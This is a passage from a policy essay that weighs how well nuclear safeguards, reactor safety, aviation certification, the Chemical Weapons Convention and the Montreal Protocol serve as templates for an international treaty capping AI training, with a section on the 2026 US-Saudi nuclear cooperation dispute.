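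The IAEA, which began work in 1957, has no such monopoly. States run their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and the agency checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. At first it mostly inspected individual plants or supplies of fuel, an approach that Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* calls clearly inadequate. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material.

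Inspectors then work much like accountants:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, receives 100 kg, ships 200 kg and ends with 375 kg. Then 25 kg is missing, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb.

This method works only for material that inspectors know about, and in 1991 they discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. The 1997 Additional Protocol gives the IAEA access to more sites and information. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) traces the protocol to the gaps that Iraq and North Korea had exposed.

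States kept much more control over reactor safety. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) leaves responsibility with the state that has jurisdiction over a reactor, although its preamble acknowledges that accidents can affect other countries. Each member must license and inspect its civil power plants, keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy, and report to the other members at least every three years. Members discuss these reports in confidence. Guidelines published by the IAEA add that nothing in this process should "dilute the national responsibility for nuclear safety".

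Outside inspectors are most useful where the state itself has a motive to cheat. That is a plausible reason for the difference, since a government may want a bomb but no government wants a meltdown on its own soil. Even so, a state can be careless about preventing one. Japan was a member of the convention when the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011, and a Japanese parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the operator.

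Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance when things were going well, but accepted a larger role for it after Iraq and North Korea violated their safeguards and after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Supporters of a training-only treaty could likewise plan to add deployment after a serious failure, but that plan assumes the world can recover from the first one.

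### The dispute over Saudi Arabia

American and Saudi ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on July 22, 2026. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the basis for a decades-long partnership. The agreement could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). That would depend on a two-year joint study of whether enrichment there makes commercial sense.

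The 20% limit sounds far below the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer, but the effort needed for enrichment is heavily concentrated at the start. Assume an enrichment plant begins with natural uranium, which contains 0.7% uranium-235, and leaves 0.3% in its waste. The standard formula for enrichment work then gives:

| Uranium-235 content | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
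| 5%, about the usual maximum for power reactors | 78% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |

A state can do more than nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb while the uranium is still legal civilian fuel. A cap on training has the same weakness if a legal model needs only a little more training to become dangerous. This is one reason the draft treaty separately limits post-training.

The second dispute is about inspection. Saudi Arabia has accepted the IAEA's standard safeguards on declared material but not the Additional Protocol. The United States negotiated a bilateral arrangement instead, which strengthens monitoring only at sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites, or to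 laboratories that develop uranium-enrichment centrifuges without using uranium.

The head of the IAEA disagrees with the critics. He called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" even without the Additional Protocol, as Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. The terms may well be good for the joint sites, but the critics worry mainly about other places.

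On December 1, the sponsors of a resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement expected the Senate to vote within days, though the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect later this month. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan classed enrichment as dangerous eighty years ago, and governments still disagree about who may enrich uranium and what inspectors should see.

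### Aviation

The 1944 Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft from design to daily operation, but leaves nearly all enforcement to states. States agree on common standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country that registers an aircraft certifies that it is fit to fly, and each country certifies its own airlines. Under Article 33, other members must recognise a certificate of airworthiness or a pilot's licence if the requirements it was issued under meet the international minimum. A state that can't meet a standard may depart from it, but must tell ICAO. The convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft.

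Mutual recognition suits aircraft because they cross borders every day. Without it, an airline flying to 50 countries might need 50 approvals for the same aircraft. ICAO audits national authorities, but it can't ground a plane.

Trager and colleagues drew partly on aviation for their plan to certify countries. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) include ICAO among their models for an organisation that would set standards for advanced AI and help states apply them. They worry that AI may change too fast for the organisation's standards to keep up.

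Mutual recognition can also spread one regulator's mistake. After the US regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX, other countries largely relied on its work, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But each country kept the power to ground the plane on its own, and China and the EU did so before the United States.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest of these treaties to covering the full cycle from development to use. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article II defines these weapons mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical such as chlorine counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as water treatment, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

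Inspectors can't see what a chemical is meant for, so the treaty also sorts chemicals into three lists, each with different controls. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, and only for research, medicine or protection. Phosgene, which has large industrial uses, is on the most lenient list. A plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes of such chemicals a year must declare its production, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes may be inspected. Belfield cites these inspections as a precedent for AI. National law covers the many smaller users, and each state must make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law.

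The Chemical Weapons Convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon has held up better than its lists of specific chemicals. The nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 belonged to a group that was not on any of the lists until members added such agents in 2019, but it was already an illegal weapon because of its purpose. A FLOP threshold also goes out of date, so a treaty might combine one with a broader ban on building or using AI to cause mass harm.

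The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped determined violators. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on people. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its definition of consumption has little to do with consumers:

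consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 20 and exports 50 counts as consuming 70 tonnes. Under a limit of 70 tonnes, its government could ban CFCs in spray cans and allow them in refrigerators, or do the reverse. The damage to the ozone layer is the same either way, which is a good reason to leave the choice to states. But as the limits approached zero, treaty members had to decide together on some exemptions, such as asthma inhalers.

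Unlike the harm from ozone-depleting chemicals, the harm from an AI model depends heavily on who uses it and for what. A better idea to borrow from the Montreal Protocol is its procedure for revising limits. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change binds every member without a new round of ratification. A cap on AI training would need a similar procedure as algorithms improve.

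The protocol had gaps too. Old refrigerators continued to leak CFCs, and manufacturers switched to other gases that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Members didn't bring those gases under the treaty until 2016. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. They detected the rise by sampling air far from the source, a method that can't reveal a secret training run or a secret copy of a model.

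### The regimes compared

| Regime | Controlled internationally | Left to states | Reason for the line | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Mines, enrichment, plutonium reactors, weapons research | Tracers, small reactors, power from denatured fuel | Inspection alone would not stop rivals | Never adopted; relied too much on denaturing |
| IAEA safeguards | Accounting for nuclear material | Ownership and operation of plants | States may want weapons | Undeclared sites |
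| Nuclear safety | Principles, reports, peer review | Licences, inspection, closure | States already fear accidents | Weak national regulators |
| Aviation | Minimum standards, recognition of certificates | Certification and enforcement | Aircraft cross borders daily | One regulator's mistake can spread |
| Chemical weapons | Ban by purpose, inspection of production sites | Smaller users, criminal law | The same chemicals have peaceful uses | Members that cheat |
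| Ozone | Production and trade | Most choices among uses | Damage doesn't depend on the use | Old equipment, substitutes, secret factories |

### How far model weights resemble uranium

Nuclear and ozone controls both depend on the controlled materials being used up. A reactor consumes its fuel, and a refrigerator eventually loses its gas. A limit on new production therefore reduces later use, even if it takes decades. Model weights don't wear out, so under a cap on training, people could keep running existing models indefinitely and on more chips each year.

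Accounting fails for a similar reason. If someone steals 25 kg of uranium, the stock is 25 kg smaller, but copying a model leaves the developer's copy unchanged.

Chips are a better match for uranium, and their supply is even more concentrated. Belfield reports that the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But a training run doesn't consume its chips, so they can be reused for another run as soon as it ends.

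The political analogy also has limits. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that some arms agreements rest partly on each side accepting that the other can destroy it. A government that thinks a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept parity, however well the treaty divides training from deployment.

### Whether a narrower treaty attracts more members

Membership figures provide little evidence that narrow treaties attract more states. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers everything from development to use, allows inspections of private factories, and has 193 members. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires much less and has roughly 100, mainly because countries without reactors have little reason to join. The Montreal Protocol has expanded from eight chemicals to nearly 100, while its membership has grown to 198.

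Other factors probably mattered more than scope. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members, and since 1990 a fund has helped developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. A treaty with many members may also lack the states that matter most. Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

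The evidence that intrusive inspection deters states is somewhat better. About 180 states have comprehensive IAEA safeguards in force, and about 140 have the Additional Protocol. The comparison is imperfect because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the safeguards but not the protocol. The Saudi agreement suggests that weaker terms can secure one state's agreement but lose another's. The Arms Control Association expects Iran to refuse the protocol and a pause in enrichment if Saudi Arabia doesn't face similar terms.

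The best evidence for a narrow treaty is the nuclear test ban of 1963. Daley describes how Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three, because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides couldn't agree on a complete ban, but within months they signed a treaty that left out underground tests. This is only one case, though, and leaving out underground tests had a serious drawback, since the nuclear powers went on to conduct more than 1,000 of them.

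Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty made agreement easier by leaving out underground tests, the only ones that required intrusive inspection. Leaving deployment out of an AI treaty would help less, because inspectors would still need access to inference sites.
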